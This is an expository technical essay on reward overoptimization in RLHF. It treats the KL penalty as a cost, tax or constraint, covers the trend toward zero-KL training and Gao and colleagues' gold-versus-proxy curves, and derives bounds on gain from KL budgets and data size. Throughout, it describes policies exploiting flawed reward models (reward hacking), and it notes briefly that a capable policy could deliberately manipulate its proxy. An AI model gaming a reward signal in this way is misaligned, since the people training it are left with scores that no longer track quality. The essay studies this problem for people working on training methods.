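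Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that, whatever weights the designer puts on the two kinds of error, a classifier worth choosing wrongly accepts only members of the low-cost group and wrongly rejects only members of the high-cost group. The result also holds for several features if costs are linear. Their example is preparation for the SAT, which wealthier applicants to American colleges can more easily afford. Subsidizing the high-cost group's costs can improve the designer's accuracy, but in some cases the designer then adjusts the classifier in a way that leaves both groups worse off.

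### A cost that the designer writes

A designer training a policy writes the cost into the training code, and so does not have to estimate β or worry that it varies between applicants. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two places to put it. Standard RLHF with PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later method that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt, adds the penalty to the training loss.

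The designer can also vary the KL penalty by domain and change the reference policy during a run, whereas a bank cannot change what it costs an applicant to save another thousand. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes adjusting the strength of the penalty for each domain and finds that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) resets the reference policy periodically during training.

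On paper, then, the designer knows the cost exactly. Running code is less exact, because it estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens. One popular estimator, K3, assigns each token the value

ρ/π − log(ρ/π) − 1,

where ρ and π are the token's probabilities under the reference and trained policies. This is never negative, and over tokens sampled from π it averages to the KL divergence. But if π gives a token a hundredth of its reference probability, the estimate for that token is 94, and its gradient pushes very hard to make the token likelier again. DeepSeek found that these pushes made training noisy and unstable, and corrected the estimator. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports a test on a model with 7 billion parameters learning mathematics at β = 0.1, in which versions of the penalty with unbiased gradients always beat one that put K3 directly in the loss. An optimizer may therefore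 follow a somewhat different cost from the one the designer wrote down.

A larger difference between the two settings is that knowing the cost helps the designer less in RLHF. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld remark that the usual assumption of known costs in strategic classification "effectively takes the sting out of Goodhart's law", because a designer who can predict every response can, for some kinds of cost, cancel its effect on accuracy. In RLHF the designer knows the cost, and the policy exploits the reward model anyway. The bank could correct its threshold because it knew both the manipulation cost and that customers with more than 10 repay. In the earlier three-response example, a designer who sets β to 1 knows the penalty per nat but not that the response with a proxy reward of 3 has a gold reward of −1, so the designer cannot make a similar correction. The main uncertainty in RLHF is about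 the reward, whereas uncertainty about the follower's cost is a central difficulty in strategic classification.

### Training with the penalty set to zero

The designer who sets the cost can also remove it. Many have done so since early 2025, mostly when training reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the KL term on the grounds that such a model can end up far from its starting point, which makes the restriction unnecessary. Because reward models are prone to reward hacking, the recipe also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. Its model scored 50 on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 30 for a basic GRPO run. The published breakdown of that gain covers five other changes but not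 the removal of the KL term.

Two months later, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's first well-known reasoning model, listed six projects that had found the KL term unnecessary or left it out and two that had kept it. One of the six, Skywork-OR1, found that with the penalty, the policy soon returned almost to the reference and its mathematics scores stopped improving. Another, Open-Reasoner-Zero, found that the penalty held back the growth in response length. *MiMo* (2025), a report on Xiaomi's reasoning model, says that removing the term frees the policy's full potential without making training unstable. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, followed DAPO in leaving the term out.

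By December 2025, removing the KL penalty was common practice according to *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, which adds that removing it caused neither overoptimization nor instability. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation also calls this common practice. The open-source library it describes sets β, the penalty's coefficient, to 0 by default, so a developer who leaves the settings alone trains with no KL penalty. The practice continued in 2026. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the penalty because two GPUs could not hold both the policy and a reference model in memory. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a November study that trains a small agent to leave a room, also uses neither a penalty nor a reference model.

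Other projects still run a second model, the reference policy, to compute a KL penalty. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a trillion-parameter reasoning model in several stages. They used the penalty in the first stage to keep the policy from drifting too far, then removed it in the second because they judged that it would needlessly restrict exploration. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a report on a model for materials science, keeps the penalty to prevent degraded language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs". *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when the penalty's weight, β, is 0, the objective no longer refers to the starting model. This can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the model had before training. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0, all policies that are always correct earn the same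 reward, including those that write badly.

These reports show that zero-KL training is normal among teams that publish their methods for training reasoning models. They provide little evidence about the largest commercial developers, whose training details are mostly secret, as *DAPO* notes. They also don't show that the penalty is obsolete where a learned reward model supplies the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, still describes the penalty as typical of RLHF. *DeepSeek-V3.2* fits the same division. It relaxes the penalty for mathematics, where rules can check answers, while its training also includes general tasks that a reward model grades. Designers thus tend to drop the penalty where they trust the score more. This is to be expected if its main purpose is to limit gaming, although exploration, memory and stability clearly matter to them too.

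A run without a reference policy can still limit how fast the policy changes. *DAPO* keeps PPO's clipping rule, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% in one round of updates. A token at 1% would stop near 1.28% in the first round, but ten rounds would take it to about 12%. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO runs that penalize KL distance from the policy that generated the latest batch of responses. Setting that penalty to zero made training collapse when rewards were sparse. These rules restrict each step but do not penalize the total distance from the starting policy, so they are a poor match for a manipulation cost, which depends on where the applicant began.

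### Cost, tax or constraint

A policy that ends up 2.84 nats from its reference has given up nothing it could have used for something else, whereas a household that fills an attic with books has less money afterwards. Training subtracts the KL penalty from a score and adjusts the network, and the penalty is not used after deployment. The penalty uses only the memory and computation needed for the reference model, and these belong to the designer.

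There is still a good case for calling the penalty a cost. Strategic classification uses the cost function c to predict what applicants will do, and an optimizer that maximizes E[r] − β KL(π ‖ ρ) picks the same policy as an agent who really paid β per nat. The population in Conger and colleagues' competing case is such an agent. The penalty's absence at deployment is a weak objection, since the household also stops paying once the school has decided. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise says that the policy "must pay" for making unlikely responses more likely.

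The analogy fails when we add up gains and losses. In the three-response example, training at β = 2 raised the average gold reward from 0.080 to 0.095, with a penalty of about 0.081. If the penalty were a real loss to someone, the net result would be 0.014, which is below the original 0.080, and training would have done harm. Nobody bears that loss, so training helped. In strategic classification, by contrast, the sound applicant who spends 1.5 to get a loan he already deserved is 1.5 worse off. Hu and colleagues count such spending when they conclude that a subsidy can hurt everyone except the designer.

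A tax fits better here, because it can change behavior without destroying what it collects. An authority sets the rate, varies it by activity and can grant exemptions, much as DeepSeek does for mathematics. The KL penalty also has a rationale like that for a pollution tax, because moving away from the reference policy takes responses into regions where the reward model is less reliable, and the proxy reward leaves out that harm. A charge per nat brings some of that harm into the objective. An ideal pollution tax equals the damage done by one more unit of pollution, but designers usually find β by trial and error, and it penalizes every nat equally, whether the nat goes toward an exploit or a better answer. Unlike a real tax, the KL penalty also raises no revenue, and its supposed taxpayer owns nothing.

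Most teams that remove the KL penalty describe it as a constraint on where the policy can go, and a constraint doesn't require anyone to bear a cost. This description is most accurate when the designer chooses a KL distance and lets the coefficient adjust, as Ziegler and colleagues did, because the limit then determines the coefficient. *ReNCE* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, uses their controller with a target of 0.01, but measures KL from the previous policy instead of a fixed reference. A designer can also set a KL budget K directly, for instance based on how much preference data is available.

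The penalty acts as a tax when the designer fixes β and as a constraint when the designer fixes a KL limit. Doubling every proxy reward changes the policy in the first case but not in the second. "Cost" is a fair description of how the policy responds to a given β, but it wrongly suggests that the penalty is a loss to someone and that its size is a fact about the agent. A qualification that is hard to obtain can be evidence of ability if able people find it easier to obtain. The penalty on a response provides no such evidence, because it depends only on the two policies' probabilities and on β, which the designer chose.

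## How gold reward rises and falls with KL distance

Penalizing a policy for its distance from the reference makes sense only if quality suffers when the policy moves too far. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022, and most later work builds on their curves. As KL distance grows, gold reward rises to a peak and then falls, while proxy reward keeps rising.

In the textbook chapter *Over Optimization*, Lambert distinguishes this fall in gold reward from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. A policy past the peak still earns high proxy reward on new prompts, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of quality. Testing on held-out prompts therefore reveals the problem only if the tester has a second measure of quality.

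### The 2022 experiment

The 6-billion-parameter gold model was InstructGPT's reward model. Gao and colleagues held out a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons it labeled to test how well each proxy predicted the gold model's choices. Two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters barely beat chance, so the team excluded them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), an early follow-up, explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and the difference in size reproduces that limitation.

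The policies were GPT-3 models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations. The team optimized them against each proxy either with PPO, which changes the policy's weights, or with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the weights unchanged, draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty, because in a separate test the penalty had widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. These runs therefore only measure KL distance, and the curves show how gold reward changes when there is no penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

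The team shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. So a gold reward of 0.5 is half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

The curves are smooth only after averaging over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" at n = 10, which had a gold reward of 0.48. With n between 100 and 1,000, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it picked a pothole, and the gold reward rose to 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole higher than the correct answer, so gold reward is itself an imperfect measure of quality.

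### The distance that best-of-n covers

Best-of-n has a simple formula for its KL distance. Rank all possible responses by proxy reward, and let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given one, so that the median response has u = 0.5. For a single draw from the reference policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below some value of u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore n uⁿ⁻¹, and this is also the factor by which best-of-n raises the probability of a response at u. KL distance is the average log of that factor:

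KL = log n + (n − 1) E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n over the winners. The distance is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. After that, each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats. No response ever becomes more than n times as likely as it was.

The formula does not depend on the reward model. Selecting by a score unrelated to quality would give the same KL distance and leave average quality unchanged. For best-of-n, KL distance therefore measures only how selective the choice was.

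The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general an upper bound on the KL distance. In their example, a model has two equally likely responses, so the true distance cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.4 at n = 10 and grows without limit. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, which makes repeated draws rare. Long answers usually meet this condition, but two-word answers such as "A sponge" may not, especially when n is in the thousands.

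The earlier example with an ordinary answer (90%), a better answer (9%) and an exploit (1%) shows both the rise and the fall. With best-of-n, the average gold reward is 0.46 at n = 10, peaks at 0.52 at n = 17, and is negative from n = 69 on. At the peak, the true KL distance is 1.5 nats, while the formula gives 1.9. The tilted policy's average gold reward never got above 0.095. Best-of-n does better here because it uses only the ranking of proxy rewards, so an exploit that scores 3 is chosen no more often than one that scores 1.1.

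### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward R against d, the square root of KL distance. Two coefficients, a and b, were enough to describe each curve:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Both a and b differ between the two methods and between proxies. A larger a makes gold reward rise faster, and a larger b makes it peak at a smaller KL distance.

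For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd. The slope reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where gold reward peaks at a²/(4b). If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, gold reward peaks at 0.8 when d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which requires an n of about 147. Gold reward would return to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, but reaching that point would require 24 million samples per prompt.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d. Setting it to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

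d = exp(a/b − 1).

Substituting this back into the formula gives a peak gold reward of b times d. If a is 0.36 and b is 0.12, then a/b is 3 and the peak is at d = e², or about 7.4, which corresponds to a KL distance of about 55 nats. Gold reward is 0.89 at the peak and returns to zero at about 403 nats.

These coefficients are invented, but the formula makes the peak of the reinforcement learning curve very sensitive to them. If b were 0.10 instead of 0.12, the peak would move from 55 nats to 181, and its height would rise to 1.35. A developer who used a fitted curve to set a KL budget would need to know a/b quite precisely.

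The curves also bear on the comparison with a pollution tax, which ideally equals the damage done by one more unit of pollution. Since d² is the KL distance, the best-of-n formula can be written as a√KL − b KL. Taken at face value, this is a gain that grows with the square root of the distance, minus a constant loss of b per nat. A fixed penalty per nat has the same form as that loss. In the reinforcement learning formula, the loss is b d log d, and beyond 1 nat each further nat adds less to it than the one before. One more nat does about a third as much damage at 100 nats as at 1 nat, so no single β could match the damage at every distance.

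The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger than for the reinforcement learning formula. The team chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (6 nats). They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (10 nats), and the curve fitted to the earlier data predicted the new results well. For reinforcement learning, they could only fit the formula to the early part of each run and check it against the rest after they had seen the full runs.

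The reinforcement learning formula also can't be right very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the result extrapolated much worse. A power law, d(a − b dᶜ), needs a third coefficient, and the best fits had a small c, which makes it nearly the same as the logarithmic form. The formula describes the measured range well, but nobody derived it from a theory of how PPO works. The team found no satisfactory formula for proxy reward, although it eventually seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d.

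### The proxy–gold gap

The proxy–gold gap is a policy's average proxy reward minus its average gold reward, with both rewards shifted so that the starting policy averages zero. It measures how much of the gain in proxy reward is not matched by a gain in gold reward. The gap opens well before gold reward peaks. In the three-response example at β = 2, training raised proxy reward by 0.14 and gold reward by 0.015, so the gap was about 0.12 while training was still improving gold reward.

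Larger proxies led to higher gold reward. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons, both coefficients for best-of-n changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for every proxy and let only b fall as the proxy grew. Under their formula, a smaller b with the same a means that gold reward peaks higher and at a larger KL distance. The trends were regular enough to predict a proxy's peak gold reward from its size.

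More preference data helped too, though the coefficients did not follow as clean a trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Going over the same 2,000 four times lowered the loss only to 0.684 and did not raise gold reward, while training once on 8,000 lowered it to 0.655 and did. Large proxies needed about as many comparisons as small ones before they started to learn. The team says that this contradicted other results at OpenAI and might be a quirk of the set-up.

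Policy size had less effect than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, and the proxy–gold gap was also almost the same, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. Two sizes are weak evidence for a general rule, and results from later experiments conflict with it.

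PPO covered far more KL distance than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a safe distance for one method does not apply to the other. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of KL distance, though PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

### Noise and failure outside the training data

Gao and colleagues trace the two coefficients to two ways in which a measure can fail. The simplest is noise. Suppose that proxy reward is gold reward plus an independent random error, that both follow normal distributions, and that gold reward has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5. A response whose proxy reward is 3 above average then has an expected gold reward of only 2 above average, because

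expected gold reward = proxy reward × 1 / (1 + 0.5).

Selecting responses with high proxy reward favors both quality and upward scoring errors, in proportion to their variances. This explains why gold reward falls below proxy reward but not why it peaks, since with this effect alone gold reward rises whenever proxy reward does. The team therefore interprets the coefficient a as showing the effect of noise. If proxy reward grows in proportion to d, the amount by which its slope exceeds a is the part of the gain that came from selecting errors.

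They attribute b, and so the fall in gold reward, mostly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length itself. Optimization then produces answers much longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. On this reading, b is smaller for larger proxies because they are more reliable on unfamiliar responses.

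The explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it separately. The proof that noise alone produces no peak assumes that gold reward is normally distributed and that the errors are either normal or confined to a very small range. The team accepts that other kinds of errors could contribute to the fall. The division is also less clear for reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning formula, a is the fitted gold reward at a distance of 1 nat. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats would change a by an amount that depends on b, so a can't measure noise alone.

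Another possible failure is that the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. This would be closest to the applicant who studies the bank's rule before moving money around. The team thought their models were too weak to do this, and they warn that the fitted curves may break down for systems that can.

### The same shape without a separate reward model

If gold reward fell only because a faulty reward model was queried on unfamiliar responses, removing the reward model might prevent the fall. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes it by training the policy directly on preference comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants with other loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using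 seven values of β for each combination of model and method. In place of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

The win rate rose and then fell with KL distance for all three methods. Runs with a low β, which let the policy move far, usually peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as KL distance kept growing. IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO and SLiC, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or none. The 1-billion-parameter models moved much farther from the reference at the same β and began to decline almost at once. Policy size clearly mattered, unlike in the PPO experiments, but a DPO policy is also its own reward model, so a smaller policy also means a smaller reward model. Gemma 2, a newer 2-billion-parameter model, showed the same trend on a different dataset.

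The PPO formula, d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL distance, fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. A quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. The data therefore support a peak and a role for the square root of KL, but they are not enough to tell which of the two formulas is right.

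DPO is known to make responses longer, so longer summaries could have explained the fall in win rate. To test this, Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL distance, but the win rate still peaked and fell, perhaps even more sharply, so length was not the only feature being exploited. They also measured how well a response's length alone predicted how much training had raised its probability. Length was the best predictor for the smallest models and for runs held closest to the reference policy. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or little room to move away from the reference policy.

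Quality can fall even without a separate proxy to exploit, because the preference data leave much of DPO's implicit reward undetermined. That reward is β times the log of how much likelier a response has become. Suppose one labeler prefers response A to B, another prefers B to A, and response C is not in the data. A policy that gives A and B half the probability each minimizes the DPO loss, but so does one that puts all the probability on C, because the loss depends only on A and B relative to each other. In small simulations, all three methods shifted substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data. The DPO loss includes the penalty coefficient, but with limited data it doesn't reliably keep the policy near the reference.

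### What later experiments changed

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons as the policy changes. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold reward rises by

b d log k.

In the worked case, where b is 0.12 and d is 7.4, four rounds would add 1.2 to a gold reward of 0.89. The second round would contribute half of that increase, and each later round less.

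Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, proxies with 70 or 160 million and a policy with 410 million, and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds. In the first round, gold reward became negative beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at large distances. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but the improvement leveled off after about three, and some overoptimization remained.

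The most reliable method was to keep all the preference data from earlier rounds and restart the policy from the original model each time. Continuing from the previous round's policy worked worst, because a policy that had gone past its peak rarely recovered. This differs from the prediction, which assumes that each round starts where the last one stopped, but doesn't cleanly refute it, because Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed 6,000 steps in every round instead of stopping after a short distance.

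Newer and larger models behave similarly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and measured best-of-n up to n = 8,192. The highest gold reward reached with each proxy kept rising, though ever more slowly, as the number of comparisons grew from 600 to 300,000. The same pattern appeared with exponential tilting, so it does not depend on best-of-n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among sampled responses, including best-of-n. It offers an algorithm for choosing how hard to select in order to stop near the peak.

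The idea that has held up least well is that two proxies with the same validation loss withstand optimization equally well, whatever mix of model size and data produced that loss. Gao and colleagues guessed this and found weak support for it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and reward models of similar accuracy led to different results.

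*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) found cases where training on a less accurate judge produced a better policy. The study replaced the usual numerical score with a language model that reads two stories and picks the better one. Some of these judges wrote out their reasoning before answering, and others answered immediately. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters, the proxies 0.6 to 14 billion, and the policies 0.6 to 8 billion. The judges that reasoned first agreed more often with the gold judge on human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced policies with a higher peak gold rating. In a separate test with one reasoning judge, a version that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

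Policy size also affected when gold reward peaked in these runs. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the largest policy reached the highest peak, but did so at about step 130 and then declined. The policy with 4 billion parameters peaked at about step 320, and the two smallest at about step 460, near the end of training. The larger policies may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, as Gao and colleagues had expected but did not see. But the timing of these peaks is measured in training steps, and a larger policy may simply move further from the reference policy in each step.

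Lowering the penalty coefficient β generally improved results, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. The KL distances recorded at those peaks were only 0.06 and 0.89. Raychev and colleagues smoothed these values and did not fit a curve to them, but the runs seem to have stayed in the range where gold reward still rises with KL distance and a stronger penalty mainly prevents improvement.

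Their results also depend heavily on which judge counts as gold. At the peak of one run, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line, and the gold judge still rated them highly. The gold judge answered at once, as did the proxies that did best, so it may share their preferences. In 42 of 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, a different model chose the story from the policy trained with a judge that answers at once, which is too close to half to confirm the difference. Lambert describes an older check that uses human preferences for both the proxy and gold measures. In 2022, Anthropic researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

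None of these later studies has found a general KL distance at which gold reward peaks. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested an objective that rewards randomness in the policy instead of closeness to a reference. The 1B and 6.9B Pythia models drifted steadily from their starting point without collapsing immediately, while the 2.8B model overoptimized severely at similar KL distances. A developer can use KL distance to track a run whose curve is already known, but a KL budget that was safe for one model may be too large for another.

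## Why gains grow with the square root of KL, and how preference data limits them

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the reward model's score rose almost in a straight line when plotted against √KL, which is why Gao and colleagues measured distance as √KL a few months later. The paper suggests that this happens because doubling a small change to the policy doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the KL divergence, so the gain grows with √KL. It also suggests that the straight line may be an upper limit on reward for a given KL divergence. A limit of that shape does exist, even for large changes, as long as very high rewards are rare enough under the reference policy.

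### The largest gain within a KL budget

The limit follows from the earlier result that, at any price β, no policy can raise reward minus penalty above β log E_ρ[exp(r/β)]. Measure r from its average under ρ, so that a policy's average reward is its gain, and write t for 1/β. Then every policy within K nats of ρ satisfies

gain ≤ K/t + (1/t) log E_ρ[exp(t r)].

This is a form of the entropy inequality. It holds for every positive t, whatever KL penalty the designer uses in training, so we can choose the t that gives the tightest bound.

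The last term depends on how often ρ produces very high rewards. If rewards under ρ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the logarithm equals t²σ²/2. Statisticians call a distribution sub-Gaussian if the logarithm never exceeds that value for some σ, which means that its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The inequality then becomes

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The first term falls as t grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the two are equal, and this gives

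gain ≤ σ√(2K).

With σ = 1 and a budget of 2 nats, the limit on the gain is 2.5 when t is 1 or 4, and it is lowest, at 2, when t is 2. With 8 nats the lowest limit is 4, so quadrupling the budget only doubles the limit. The first nat allows a gain of up to 1.41. The second raises the limit by 0.59, the tenth by 0.23 and the hundredth by 0.07.

The bound also implies that raising average reward by g takes at least g²/(2σ²) nats. A gain of one σ takes at least half a nat, and a gain of three σ takes at least 4.5. At a fixed β, the penalty is therefore at least quadratic in the gain, like the quadratic manipulation costs in strategic classification. Those costs, however, are quadratic in how far the applicant's features move rather than in how far the average score moves.

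When rewards are normally distributed, the gain reaches the limit exactly. Exponential tilting then shifts the whole reward distribution up by σ²/β without changing its spread, at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) from the original. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) proves that no other distribution with the same mean has as small a KL divergence from the original.

For other distributions, σ can be much larger than the standard deviation. In the three-response example, the proxy rewards have a standard deviation of 0.41 under the reference policy. With σ = 0.41, the limit on the gain at 2.84 nats would be 0.97, but the policy at β = 0.5 gains 2.16. The exploit's reward is seven standard deviations above the mean, yet the exploit occurs once in a hundred responses, far more often than a normal distribution would allow. Rewards with a range of 3 are always sub-Gaussian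 with σ = 1.5, which gives a valid limit of about 3.6. If rewards have heavy tails and no upper bound, the limit can fail altogether, a problem that *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines.

### Earlier uses of the bound, and how closely training approaches it

Russo and Zou (2016), in *Controlling Bias in Adaptive Data Analysis Using Information Theory*, developed the bound for a different purpose, to study analysts who look through many results before choosing one to report. In an extended version, *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015), an analyst tests 2,000 genes and reports the one that correlates best with weight loss. The chosen estimate tends to be too high because the choice favors upward errors. Russo and Zou prove that the average overstatement is at most σ√(2I), where σ describes the spread of the errors and I is the mutual information between the errors and the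 choice, which measures in nats how much you learn about one from the other. For the largest of 2,000 independent normal errors, I is log 2,000, so the average overstatement is at most 3.9σ.

The same KL bound thus limits both a policy's gain in reward and how much error selection can pick up. The bound alone does not determine which of the two a given policy will get.

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) applied the inequality to reward-model training. Mroueh stresses that no algorithm can beat the limit, because it depends only on the reward's tails under the reference policy. Somewhat heavier (sub-gamma) tails add a term proportional to K. The same limit covers best-of-n sampling, with log n − (n − 1)/n in place of K. If rewards are normal with mean 0 and σ = 1, the best of 10 responses averages 1.54, against a limit of 1.67,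 and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24, against a limit of 3.44.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the upper bound with an exact value. For the optimal policy π* at price β,

gain = β [KL(π* ‖ ρ) + KL(ρ ‖ π*)].

This follows from averaging the earlier formula for the reward, r = β log(π*/ρ) + β log Z, under each policy and subtracting. In the three-response example at β = 1, the two distances are 0.33 and 0.18, and their sum, 0.51, equals the rise in average proxy reward from 0.12 to 0.63.

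The exact gain can also be estimated before training, from the reference policy's responses and their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for a 1-billion-parameter summarizer and for a 7-billion-parameter model answering prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. They compared the best possible gain at each KL distance with the gains from four methods. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every distance tested, though it needed nearly 10,000 samples per prompt at the largest. PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short at every distance, even after an extensive search for good settings. PPO's heavy use of KL in the 2022 experiments therefore looks like inefficiency. The policy changes in ways that increase its KL distance but add little reward, so it is not the best response that the cost analogy assumes.

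### How the number of comparisons caps the gain

The limit σ√(2K) would hold even for a policy that knew the gold reward of every response. A real policy depends on a finite set of comparisons, which limits the gain further. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias prove that with M comparisons the gain in gold reward is at most of order √min(K, log M).

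The model starts with a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given response suits a given prompt with probability p. Someone chooses M pairs of responses without knowing their rewards or the prompt, and an annotator marks the better one in each pair. The reference policy is independent of the rewards, so its average gold reward is the mean of the pool. The trained policy uses the comparisons and the prompt to pick a response.

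M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. They provide no information about the other responses, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. Any gain has to come from compared responses that suit the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of them. Even with their exact gold rewards, a policy could do no better than choose the best one, or an average response if they were all worse than that.

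Let G be the gain from that ideal choice, which is never below zero. Then exp(tG) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t × gain) over the suitable compared responses. Averaging gives

E[exp(tG)] ≤ 1 + 2pM exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2).

The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential, so taking logarithms and dividing by t yields

E[G] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t minimizes it. Combining the two limits gives

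gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The argument depends only on how many responses the annotator's answers cover, so the cap is the same whether those answers are accurate or noisy.

Suppose σ is 1 and p is 1%. With 600 comparisons, the data cover about 12 suitable responses per prompt, and the gain is capped at 2.26. Increasing the KL budget beyond 2.6 nats doesn't increase the gain further. With 300,000 comparisons, the cap is 4.17, and a budget above 8.7 nats adds nothing. The cap less than doubles with 500 times as much data. Doubling the 2.26 cap would take about 1.4 million comparisons.

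### Choosing a KL budget from the amount of data

Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like log(pM). With ten times as many comparisons, K could rise by about 2.3 nats. Best-of-n also adds about 2.3 nats when n grows tenfold, so n can grow roughly in proportion to M.

The rule also determines β, the penalty per nat. For normally distributed rewards, the β that uses a budget of K nats is σ/√(2K), which in the example falls from 0.44 with 600 comparisons to 0.24 with 300,000. A designer who collects more labels can therefore penalize each nat less. In strategic classification, by contrast, collecting more training data doesn't change the applicants' manipulation cost.

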